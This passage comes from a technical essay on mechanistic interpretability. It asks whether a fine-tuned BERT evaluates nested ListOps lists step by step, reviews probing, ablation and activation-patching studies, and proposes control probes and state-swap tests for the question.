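The transformer with the wave pattern was slightly better on lists of 21 to 40 tokens and fell to chance level on longer ones. This shows that the way a network represents position can ruin its results on longer lists, whatever method it uses on short ones. BERT didn't collapse in this way, perhaps because its original training on English had already given it usable vectors for later positions.

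Depth alone had a large effect. For the ALiBi transformer, raising the maximum depth from 3 to 5 lowered accuracy by 44 points on lists no longer than those in training. Making these deeper lists longer lowered it by only another 8 points. Ballout and colleagues report accuracy only by length, so the effects of depth and position can't be separated in their results.

The LSTM has no tree structure, yet it got half of the longer lists right at a maximum depth of 3. Hupkes and colleagues found a recurrent network that generalised to longer arithmetic expressions by keeping a running result instead of using recursion. A score well above chance on longer lists is therefore weak evidence of staged evaluation.

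Two further tests of the BERT trained on short lists would be more informative. The first would give it short lists with the position vectors normally used for tokens 200 to 250. If accuracy fell sharply, position would be at least part of the problem. The second would test it on long lists with a nesting depth of 2, and on deeper lists of at most 50 tokens.

### Lists that force the full computation

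A good test list gives a different answer under each candidate rule, so that a wrong answer is informative too. One example is `[MIN 8 [MAX 2 [MIN 9 5 6] 3] 7]`:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Evaluate everything | 5 |
| Evaluate two levels and ignore deeper brackets | 3 |
| Apply the root operator to the outer digits | 7 |
| Take the smallest digit anywhere | 2 |
| Give the most common answer for MIN | 0 |

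If BERT's errors on many such lists matched the second rule, that would suggest it evaluates the outer levels and neglects the inner ones. Correct answers would rule out these four shortcuts, but BERT could still be computing a running result from left to right.

The data set that Csordás and colleagues built to control depth follows a similar principle. For each list, they calculated what they call its dependency depth. They drew the tree of operations, removed every branch that MIN, MAX or MED had not selected, and measured the depth of what was left. SUM keeps all its branches. Three lists with a nesting depth of 3 show the effect:

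| List | Answer | Dependency depth |
|---|---|---|
| `[MAX 8 [MIN 9 4 [MAX 1 5]] 3]` | 8 | 1 |
| `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 [MAX 1 5]] 3]` | 4 | 2 |
| `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 6 [MAX 1 5]] 3]` | 5 | 3 |

In the first list, MAX selects the outer 8 and discards the whole MIN branch. In the second, the answer is the 4 inside the MIN list, so the innermost MAX is discarded. Only the third list's answer comes from its innermost list.

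Csordás and colleagues included equal numbers of lists at each dependency depth. The training lists went up to a depth of 5 and the test lists started at 7. Both had at most 50 tokens, so deeper lists weren't necessarily longer. An ordinary transformer got 98% right at the training depths and 74% on the deeper lists. An LSTM fell from 99% to 71%. Their own network, which can leave a token unchanged until it is needed, stayed at 99%. Near-perfect scores on familiar depths, such as BERT's 99.9% on short lists, therefore don't show that a network has learned a method that works at any depth.

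Dependency depth doesn't exclude every shortcut. `[MAX 2 [MAX 3 8] 1]` has a dependency depth of 2 because the 8 comes from the inner list, but a model can solve it by taking the largest digit. For modified ListOps, one would also have to merge nested operators of the same kind before measuring the depth.

Applying the measure to the BERT study would require no new training. FIRST and LAST select a single element, like MAX and MIN, so the same pruning works for them. Of the four published lists in the table above, three have a dependency depth of 1 and the LAST list has a depth of 2. If most of the 2,000 test lists are similarly shallow, BERT could reach 95.1% accuracy with little nested computation. If many still have a depth of 4 or more after merging, and BERT gets most of those right, shortcuts that ignore deep brackets could not explain its score.

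## Can the values of sub-lists be read out of a network's hidden states?

Researchers have read intermediate results out of the hidden states of several networks that solve nested tasks. Ballout and colleagues trained no probes, so their study doesn't show whether this can be done for BERT on lists. Testing it would take some care, because a probe can easily compute the maximum or minimum of a sub-list itself.

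### How a probe works

To build a probe for sub-list values, a researcher runs many lists through the trained network and saves the hidden state of one token after one layer, such as the MIN token of `[MIN 9 4 7]` after layer 8. The label for that vector is the sub-list's value, 4. The probe then learns to predict the labels from the vectors, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each digit v from 0 to 9 a score

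$$s_v=a_v\cdot h+b_v$$

and picks the digit with the highest score. Here h is the hidden state, and a_v and b_v are what the probe learns. For BERT-base, that makes 7,690 parameters.

The probe's accuracy on new lists measures how well weighted sums of the 768 numbers in h can recover the value. Repeating this for every layer shows where accuracy rises. If BERT evaluates nested lists in stages, accuracy should rise in earlier layers for inner sub-lists than for the lists that contain them.

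Researchers have to compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy it could get by guessing. A probe that always answers 9 for MAX lists of five random digits is right about 41% of the time without using the hidden state. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the value may be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read. For quantities on a continuous scale, researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

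### A network that handled nesting without recursion

Hupkes and colleagues used linear probes to find out which of two procedures a network followed on nested arithmetic. The expressions contain whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets, as in `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))`, which equals −1. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state of 15 numbers. It was trained on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and its error rose only slowly as expressions grew to nine numbers.

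The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the current result and starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it combines the stored result with the bracket's result. The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It stores only signs, which it uses to determine whether to add or subtract after a closing bracket.

| After reading | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored result | Cumulative: current result |
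|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| the last brackets | −1 | none | −1 |

In effect, the cumulative strategy removes the brackets and computes 5 − 2 + 3 − 7, so it never computes the value of `(2 - 3)`.

Hupkes and colleagues trained one probe to predict the recursive results after every symbol and another to predict the cumulative ones. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the cumulative probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 and the recursive probe's at 0.52. A third probe predicted whether the network was adding or subtracting, with 93% accuracy on expressions of that length. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

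The cumulative strategy fits the network poorly on one type of expression. In a right-branching expression such as `(1 - (2 - (3 - 4)))`, all the brackets close at the end, so the cumulative strategy never needs a stored sign. It does need one in the left-branching `(((1 - 2) - 3) - 4)`, where more numbers follow each closing bracket. Right-branching expressions should therefore be easier, but the network made much larger errors on them, and the cumulative probes also did badly. The recursive strategy would have difficulty with these expressions because it has to store the 1 and the 2 until the brackets close. Hupkes and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

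Still, recursion was the worse description of how this network handled longer nested input, so BERT's scores on longer lists can't establish recursion either. The experiment also shows why it helps to test two procedures against each other. Both strategies produce the same values on left-branching expressions, so some correlation is inevitable, and the 0.52 alone might have been mistaken for moderate support for recursion.

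### Intermediate results in transformers

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) asked in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* whether a language model works out 3 × 3 before it adds the 2 in `2 + 3 * 3 =`. They gave Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B 8,547 expressions with three one-digit numbers and two operators, and analysed the 4,401 it answered correctly. The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, revealed the intermediate value in 63.6% of the expressions, in layers 16 to 27. A linear probe could already predict the value after the first layer, with a high R².

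A high R² this early doesn't require any multiplication. If b and c are independent and equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9, their product is

$$bc=25+5(b-5)+5(c-5)+(b-5)(c-5)$$

Only the last term needs a multiplication, and it accounts for 12% of the variance. A linear probe on a state that holds only the two numbers would reach an R² of 0.88 for products and 1 for sums. The mix of operators in the experiment would change the exact figures, but the researchers report no such baseline.

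They also trained a probe to predict from an operator's first-layer vector whether the operator applies first or second, and it was right 100% of the time. This is hierarchy in the weak sense, since the probe predicts how the expression is grouped and not the value of any part.

Trained probes often detect a value at earlier layers than the logit lens does. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), linear probes read sums and carries from the language model Qwen3-4B with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24, whereas the logit lens finds little before layer 30. The values are present in the earlier layers, but not yet in the form that the output layer reads. Applying BERT's own classifier to a MIN token could therefore miss a value that a trained probe would find.

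Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, studied TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing entries in a table from the other rows. They had it predict z in rows that followed the rule z = a·b + c, and used a linear probe to look for the intermediate product a·b. The probe's R² rose sharply at layer 6 and dropped in the last layer. They take this as evidence that the model follows the order of operations.

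But other probes in the same study could read the final answer z with a very high R² at layer 5, along with the inputs. If a state holds both z and c, a linear probe can get the product as z − c, even if the model never computed it as a separate step. The answer was also readable at the same layer as the product or earlier, which doesn't support staged computation, though this comparison is rough because the probes read different sets of tokens. Modified ListOps has a similar problem, since a sub-list that supplies the answer has the same value as the answer.

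Gupta and colleagues also describe a probe that may have succeeded for the wrong reason. They tried to read the coefficients of linear rules from TabPFN's states. This failed across separately fitted tables but worked when they merged the tables into one and added a column identifying the rule. They suspect that the successful probes detected which rule a row belonged to rather than the rule's coefficients.

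Training can also affect whether an intermediate value is readable. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task with two nested exponentials. The inner result was more readable when the model had received examples of the separate steps than when it hadn't. BERT's training on lists is closer to the second case because it supplied only final answers.

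### Hidden symbols in artificial grammars

The closest match to BERT's size and input length is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers with 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 dimensions, like BERT-base, on strings from artificial grammars. A grammar starts from a root symbol and replaces each symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. For example, one rule replaces the symbol 7 with 2 2 1. Recovering the hidden symbols from a string resembles reduction, because both replace a group of symbols with a single one. The strings are typically 200 to 350 tokens long and locally ambiguous.

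Linear probes then predicted the hidden symbol above each token at each level. The table gives their accuracy for the hardest grammar. DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and both it and the GPT version shown represent the relative positions of tokens.

| Level | GPT | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the tokens) | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
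| 3 | 92.9% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| 2 (just below the root) | 93.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that encoders like BERT don't learn the deep levels well. On this grammar, DeBERTa is slightly more accurate than GPT at levels 5 and 4, and its accuracy falls only near the root, where it is just nine points above the untrained network. On five of the seven grammars, its accuracy was above 99% at every level, so the weakness is limited to the top levels of hard grammars. They trained each network only once.

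They attribute the weakness to DeBERTa's training task, filling in hidden tokens. Perhaps 20 surrounding tokens are enough for that, so the network doesn't need to parse the whole string. BERT was originally trained on the same kind of task, but its fine-tuning on lists was different, because the answer to a list can depend on a digit hundreds of tokens away. The result is therefore a reason to test BERT on deep lists, but it doesn't imply that BERT will fail.

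Two other findings are relevant to where to look in BERT. In the GPT models, the state at or next to the last token of a group was enough to identify the group's symbol, but DeBERTa didn't keep the deep symbols there. A GPT model has access only to the tokens up to its current position, so the end of a group is the first place where it has the whole group. BERT could store a value anywhere because every position has access to the whole list. In the GPT models, symbols nearer the root also became readable only in deeper layers, as staged evaluation predicts.

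The last layer may be a poor place to look for the values of sub-lists. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained GPT-2-style networks to complete strings from a three-level grammar. The middle layers encoded the most abstract symbols, and the second half of each network refined the prediction.

Linear probes could plausibly read out this kind of information. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* that a transformer can keep the symbols of each level in a linear subspace of its hidden states. They constructed such a network by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training produces one.

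### Control tasks

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task that the hidden states don't solve. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

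| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one is also good at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Controls can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Evidence for staged evaluation in BERT would depend on comparing layers, so each layer would need its own control.

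Selectivity is a disputed measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions whether a control score reflects only the probe.

A control has to match whatever the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probe could have exploited position, because hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning had the desired label more often. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For lists, one could shuffle the values among sub-lists with the same operator, length and place in the list.

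The direct equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each combination of operator and digits a random value, so that `[MIN 9 4 7]` might always count as 2. With three digits per sub-list, the probe would have 4,000 combinations to memorise. But this control would miss the main danger with lists, which is that a probe can calculate a maximum without memorising anything.

### When the probe finds the maximum itself

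Suppose the MIN token has only collected the contents of its sub-list. Its state records the operator, as m = 1 for MAX or m = −1 for MIN, and which digits are present, as c_v = 1 if digit v is in the sub-list and 0 if it isn't. Nothing in the state indicates which digit is the smallest. A linear probe could still use the scores

$$s_v=20\,c_v+m\,v$$

For `[MIN 9 4 7]`, the 9 scores 20 − 9 = 11, the 4 scores 16 and the 7 scores 13, while absent digits score 0 or less, so the probe outputs 4. For MAX, the scores are 29, 24 and 27, so it outputs 9. This single linear probe is right for every MAX and MIN sub-list of plain digits even though the network has not compared the digits, so using a simple probe doesn't solve the problem.

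A standard check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this for a transformer that finds a given digit of a number in another base. Linear probes predicted the quantities in the textbook formula with R² values of 0.94 to 1.00 from the hidden states, but only 0.25 to 0.50 from the raw numbers. For MAX and MIN, BERT's hidden states couldn't improve on the raw input, because a probe could already reach 100% from an input that marks which digits are present.

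SUM doesn't have this problem. The last digit of the sum is 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5), and 5 for (0, 5) and (5, 0). A linear probe that reads the two digits separately scores each possible answer by adding one contribution from each digit. For any answer, its scores for the first two pairs add up to the same total as its scores for the last two, because both sets contain the same digits in the same places. The probe therefore can't score 0 above 5 for the first two pairs and 5 above 0 for the last two. If a linear probe could read such sums from a hidden state, the network would have done at least part of the arithmetic, but SUM is the operator that BERT failed to learn.

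### A fair probe for BERT

For MAX and MIN, the probe needs a comparison that is equally easy to calculate from the digits, such as the result of the opposite operator. At the MIN token of `[MIN 9 4 7]`, one probe would predict 4 and a second would predict 9, the result MAX would give. Both probes should do about equally well if the state holds only the collected digits, but the first should do much better if BERT has reduced the sub-list and kept only the result. Equal scores wouldn't rule out a reduction, because BERT might keep the digits as well as the result.

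Another option is to train a probe on MAX sub-lists only and test it on MIN sub-lists. For `[MIN 9 4 7]`, a probe that reads a stored value should output 4, while one that computes the largest digit should output 9. The probe could also fail because BERT stores values differently for each operator, but if it often output the largest digit, that would show it was computing the maximum itself.

A probe for a sub-list's value should be tried first on the operator token, since digits attend to their operators in layers 5 and 6, and then on the closing bracket. The highlighted digits in layer 10 need a different probe, because a 4 can be identified from its hidden state whether or not BERT selected it. This probe should predict whether a digit is its sub-list's value, using examples where the same digit follows the same operator but is the value in only one of them. For example, 5 is the value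 of `[MAX 3 5 2]` but not of `[MAX 3 5 8]`.

The probes should cover the input vectors and all 12 layers. Before layer 1, the operator token has received nothing from the digits, so accuracy should be no better than guessing from the operator and its position. Nested sub-lists would then test the order of evaluation. In `[MAX 7 [MIN 6 [MAX 1 8 3] 5] 2]`, the inner MAX comes to 8, the MIN to 5 and the whole list to 7, so the three values can be told apart. If BERT evaluates the list in stages, the 8 should become readable at the inner MAX token in a lower layer than the 5 at the MIN token. As in the study by Hupkes and colleagues, a rival probe should be trained to predict the running result from left to right.

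Several baselines would be needed:

| Comparison | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| Always giving the operator's most common value | High accuracy from frequent 9s and 0s |
| The result of the opposite operator | Digits that BERT has collected but not compared |
| Values shuffled among sub-lists of the same form and place | Clues from position |
| The final answer as the label | A probe that reads the answer to the whole list |
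| The same probe on BERT before fine-tuning | Information that doesn't come from training on lists |

The training and test sets should have no sub-lists in common, so that the probe can't score well by memorising them. The 2,000 existing test lists would provide enough data without further training of BERT. A list of 200 to 400 tokens probably contains 20 or more operators, so together they would supply tens of thousands of sub-lists.

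## When intermediate values can be read out, does the network use them?

Networks use some of the intermediate values that probes can read from them but not others, and researchers can tell which are used only by intervening on the network. One transformer held the result of every step in the textbook method for its task, but the part that researchers tested passed none of these intermediate results on to the output. In another transformer, researchers could follow a value from step to step until it became the answer. Ballout and colleagues did not intervene on BERT's hidden states, so it is unknown which case BERT resembles.

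### Removing information

In an ablation, researchers remove something from a network during a run and see how the output changes. For `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]`, they could overwrite the hidden state of the MIN token with zeros after layer 8, then run layers 9 to 12. If the answer changed from 4 to 3, the larger of the outer digits, the ablation would seem to have removed the sub-list from the calculation.

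The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original state. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeros and random noise can push a network far from its usual states, so the output may change only because the later layers have never processed anything similar. Mean ablation inserts the average state of the MIN token over many lists. This removes what differs between lists, such as the value of the sub-list, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that the token is a MIN. Resample ablation inserts the state from another list instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that the two methods are quite different, because mean ablation measures the effect of one average state, while resample ablation averages the effects of many real ones.

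Researchers can also erase a single direction from a state and leave the rest alone. If p is a vector of length 1 that points in this direction, the new state is

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Ablation results are hard to interpret whether or not the answer changes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, and found that later components partly made up for the loss. The compensation varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information. If the answer does change, it's still unclear which part of the removed information mattered. For example, if the MIN token's state holds the digits 9, 4 and 7 as well as their minimum, zeroing it removes both the digits and the result.

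### Swapping states between two inputs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend swapping states over ablation in most situations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. The test has four steps:

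1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the state at L, which should represent 9.
2. Start a second run on (1, 2, 3), where the normal answer is 6.
3. When this run reaches L, replace its state with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the network finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If L has no influence, the output stays at 6, and if L already holds the whole sum, the output is 15. An ablation could show only that the answer had changed, but for the swap the hypothesis predicts a specific answer that neither input gives by itself.

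Inserting a state from a normal run into a run on an altered input tests whether that state is enough to restore the original answer. Inserting a state from the altered run into the normal run tests whether the network needs the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

### Swaps in a fine-tuned BERT

Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to BERT-base, the model Ballout and colleagues used. They fine-tuned it to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The correct label can be worked out step by step up a tree, where the relation between the two nouns combines with the relation between their adjectives to give the relation between the noun phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. BERT predicted the label from the [CLS] token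 and was right on 88.5% of the test pairs.

For each step in the tree, the researchers took a state from one sentence pair, inserted it into a run on another, and compared BERT's new label with the one the tree predicted for the mixture. They used 1,000 pairs that BERT had labelled correctly, giving a million combinations for each layer and token tested. For the object noun phrase, the best location was the first sentence's adjective in layer 4. Probes could read the relation at nearly all locations, but swaps worked at only a few. A successful probe at BERT's MIN token would therefore be a poor guide to whether BERT uses that token.

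Geiger and colleagues had only partial success. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted label, and their conclusions hold only for those examples. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had a similar result in an earlier experiment, described in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They chose the most promising of 36 locations in BERT, which was a word position in layer 3, and found four large subsets of their data on which the swaps worked as predicted.

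The training data for the 2021 experiment also helped BERT learn the tree, because it included labels for the relations between smaller phrases. Without those labels, accuracy fell to 54.5%. The BERT trained on lists had labels only for the final answers. So BERT can use intermediate results from a tree, but the list task gave it less guidance to do so.

### Changing a number in a bracketed sum

Arithmetic with brackets is closer to ListOps. In *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers* (2023), Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on expressions such as (154 − 38) − (290 − 67), with up to five additions or subtractions. Like BERT, the model answers from the last hidden state of [CLS], but it outputs a number instead of a class. On 10,000 new expressions, its predictions explained 99.88% of the variation in the correct answers.

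The researchers joined the hidden states of all tokens in a layer into one long vector and used principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which these vectors varied most. For expressions of the form a − (b − c), one direction in layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with b. If the three numbers are independent and equally spread, b has a correlation of only 0.71 with the bracket's result and −0.58 with the answer, so the direction must track b rather than either of those.

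They then changed the strength of this direction during a run. With H for the layer's long vector and p for the direction, the altered vector is

$$H'=H+(r-1)\,(p^{\top}H)\,p$$

Setting r to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 erases the direction, and setting it to 2 doubles it. For 617 − (555 − 602), which equals 664, varying r moved the prediction between about 200 and 1,000. A prediction of 700, for instance, would be correct if b were 519 instead of 555. The researchers used the predictions in this way to calculate which value of b each strength stood for. They then compared these strengths with the ones they measured when they changed b in the input. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.986 and an R² of 0.687.

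A direction in layer 4 also correlated with b (0.81), which many researchers would accept as a sign that the layer encodes b. But the calculated strengths were far from the measured ones, with an R² of about −10,600 in the same comparison. Matsumoto and colleagues conclude that the network uses this direction less for its prediction.

Their experiment shows that a transformer whose output is read from [CLS] uses the number b, which it has encoded along one direction, but b is part of the input. The bracket's result, b − c, would be the equivalent of a sub-list's value, and the researchers don't report manipulating it. The network may not compute b − c, since a − (b − c) equals a − b + c. It could add the three numbers with the right signs, much like the recurrent network that followed the cumulative strategy.

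### Readable values that go nowhere

Darade and Thorat tested values that a network really would have to calculate. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The textbook formula is

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

In base 16, for example, 100 is 6 × 16 + 4, so the digit at position 0 is 4 and the digit at position 1 is 6. One way to apply the formula is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starts, were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of numbers and bases absent from training.

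The high probe scores mentioned earlier are consistent with the networks following these steps. Probes read B^D and the quotient N/B^D (with an R² of 0.96) best at the token for D, and the final answer best late in the network, at the output positions. However, probes also read the intermediate quantities well in networks with random parameters, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the random networks' score and a perfect score.

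To find out whether the output positions used the quotient, the researchers first blocked attention from those positions to the D token. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Accuracy was still 91% when they blocked it in only the last eight layers, but fell to 35% when they also blocked it in the second layer. The output positions therefore depended mostly on information they received from the D token in very early layers.

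Darade and Thorat then used swaps to identify what the output positions collected. For each prompt, they chose three donor prompts, each of which differed from it in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. In every layer, they let the output positions attend to the donor's D token instead of the original and left everything else unchanged. If the D token supplied the quotient, all three donors should change the answer, because the quotient depends on all three inputs. The example donors in the table are for the prompt with N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, whose answer is 6.

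| The donor differs in | Example | Donor's answer | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | N = 200 | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| Base | B = 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Position | D = 0 | 4 | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions used the D token only to determine which digit to give, and took nothing from it that depended on the number or the base. The D token's hidden state contained the quotient, but the output positions did not use it. A search for the attention links that the networks needed gave a consistent result. A fifth of the links were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and they carried N, B and D to the output positions by mostly separate routes.

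Darade and Thorat note that they tested only one route, from the D token to the output positions. They did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs, so the networks may still carry out the textbook steps there. Their search also doesn't prove that the links they found are the only sufficient set or the smallest one.

Darade and Thorat also suggest why a network might hold a value that it doesn't use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one token can leave similar traces at others.

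### When the tokens matter

A token's usefulness can also depend on the layer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model with the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as BERT-base. It divides an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and classifies from [CLS]. They fine-tuned it to count one to ten objects, and it made no errors on the test images.

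In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from an object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the patch's state no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but swapping the state did change the prediction. A probe on the [CLS] token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, though swapping the token's state changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into [CLS] until then.

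In one swap, Huang and Chang took an object's state from an image with two objects and put it in place of the same object's state in an image with one. The image still had one object, but with states from the middle layers, the prediction rose from 1 to 2. The patch for a single object therefore carried information about the whole image. In the list task, a MIN token in BERT might likewise carry the answer to the whole list rather than the value of its own sub-list. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained network, so the exact layers may not carry over to other models.

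An intervention can also confirm what an attention map suggests. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer networks to complete strings of nested brackets. In the second layer, each closing bracket gave nearly all its attention to the opening bracket it had to match. On the harder versions of the task, blocking this link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

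Probes could also recover the nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions, but erasing the direction they used had no effect on accuracy. The network may still use the information, because other interventions showed that such directions help compute the second layer's attention. Sharma and colleagues add that finding a matching bracket depends on a single token, and that the result might differ for tasks that combine several values.

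Researchers could run the same blocking test on BERT's layer 10, where the value of a sub-list often stands out on the attention maps. In `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]`, they would block attention to the 4 in that layer and, as a comparison, block attention to the 9. If neither change affected the answer across many such lists, BERT probably doesn't use the attention highlighted in layer 10 to compute the answer.

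### Networks that do use intermediate steps

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found a transformer that works through several steps in order. It had 12 layers and learned to run 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` among irrelevant ones, and the network would have to give the value of z. The answer, 8, takes three steps to reach, and the longest chains had four. The trained network was right more than 99.9% of the time. As in modified ListOps, the answer is always a digit in the input.

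The researchers replaced the 8 with another digit and copied hidden states from the altered program's run into the original run, one token and one layer at a time. If the output changed to the new digit, that token carried the value at that layer. The value was first at the 8, then at the b in `q = b`, then at the q in `z = q`, and finally at the query. Most of the movement happened between layers 6 and 10, and later steps of the chain happened in higher layers.

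They also located the digits in ten directions of the hidden state and the variable names in another 26. Swapping only the ten digit directions produced the expected change in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name directions did so in 87.08%. In the longest chains, which had four steps, the signal disappeared after the second step, so this method did not trace them completely.

Early in training, the network often copied the digit from the first line, which helped it get 56% of the programs right. The finished network still did this when the answer was on the first line. In those programs, swapping the final token's state in layer 2, long before the network works through the steps of the chain, changed the answer more than 80% of the time. BERT might likewise evaluate some lists in stages and use a shortcut on others, so researchers should separate the lists that a shortcut can solve from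 the rest before analysing them.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested which of two procedures a one-layer network had learned for finding the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could either square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference.

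The method, circuit probing, searches the network for a set of weights that produces similar outputs when the intermediate value is the same and different outputs otherwise, instead of training a classifier on the network's states. For example, the squares of 2 and 111 both leave the remainder 4, so weights that compute a² should produce similar outputs for both. Weights that only identified the number a would score 50%. The score was 99% for each of the squares and 1% for the sum and the difference.

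Removing the selected weights reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to below 1%, but those weights made up 53% of the block. State swaps show more convincingly that the network uses the squares. When the researchers searched for directions that would act as a² or b² in a swap, 98% to 99% of the swaps gave the expected answer, compared with 1% for the sum and the difference.

A second experiment shows how ablation can mislead. A network trained on a² + b does not need b², but a linear probe could read b² with 100% accuracy because b² can be computed from b. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected if the network held only b. When Lepori and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to find b², they also damaged the information about b, so the network's accuracy dropped and b² wrongly looked important.

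If erasing the minimum from BERT's MIN token lowered accuracy, that wouldn't show that BERT uses the minimum. A linear probe can work out the minimum from a record of which digits are present, so researchers would have to erase that record too to keep the probe from recovering it. BERT might have needed only the digits.

### A swap test for BERT

If BERT solves `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]`, it answers 4. The proposed test replaces the MIN token's hidden state after a chosen layer with its state from one of three donor lists. The first donor has a sub-list that comes to 6. The second has a sub-list that also comes to 4, but the other digits are different and the 4 is in a different place. The third has the same sub-list as the first, but the full list comes to 8.

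The answers that BERT should then give depend on what the MIN token contributes:

| Donor list | MIN holds the value of its sub-list | MIN marks which element to keep | BERT doesn't use MIN for this | MIN holds the answer to the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 6 7] 3]` | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| `[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5 4] 3]` | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| `[MAX 8 [MIN 9 6 7] 3]` | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If BERT evaluates the list in stages and stores the value at the operator, the three donors should produce 6, 4 and 6. If the MIN token only records that the second element is the smallest, the first donor would change nothing, because its smallest element is also the second. The second donor would then point to the third element, which is a 7 in the original list. The third donor addresses a problem Huang and Chang found in images, where a token for one part carried information about the whole.

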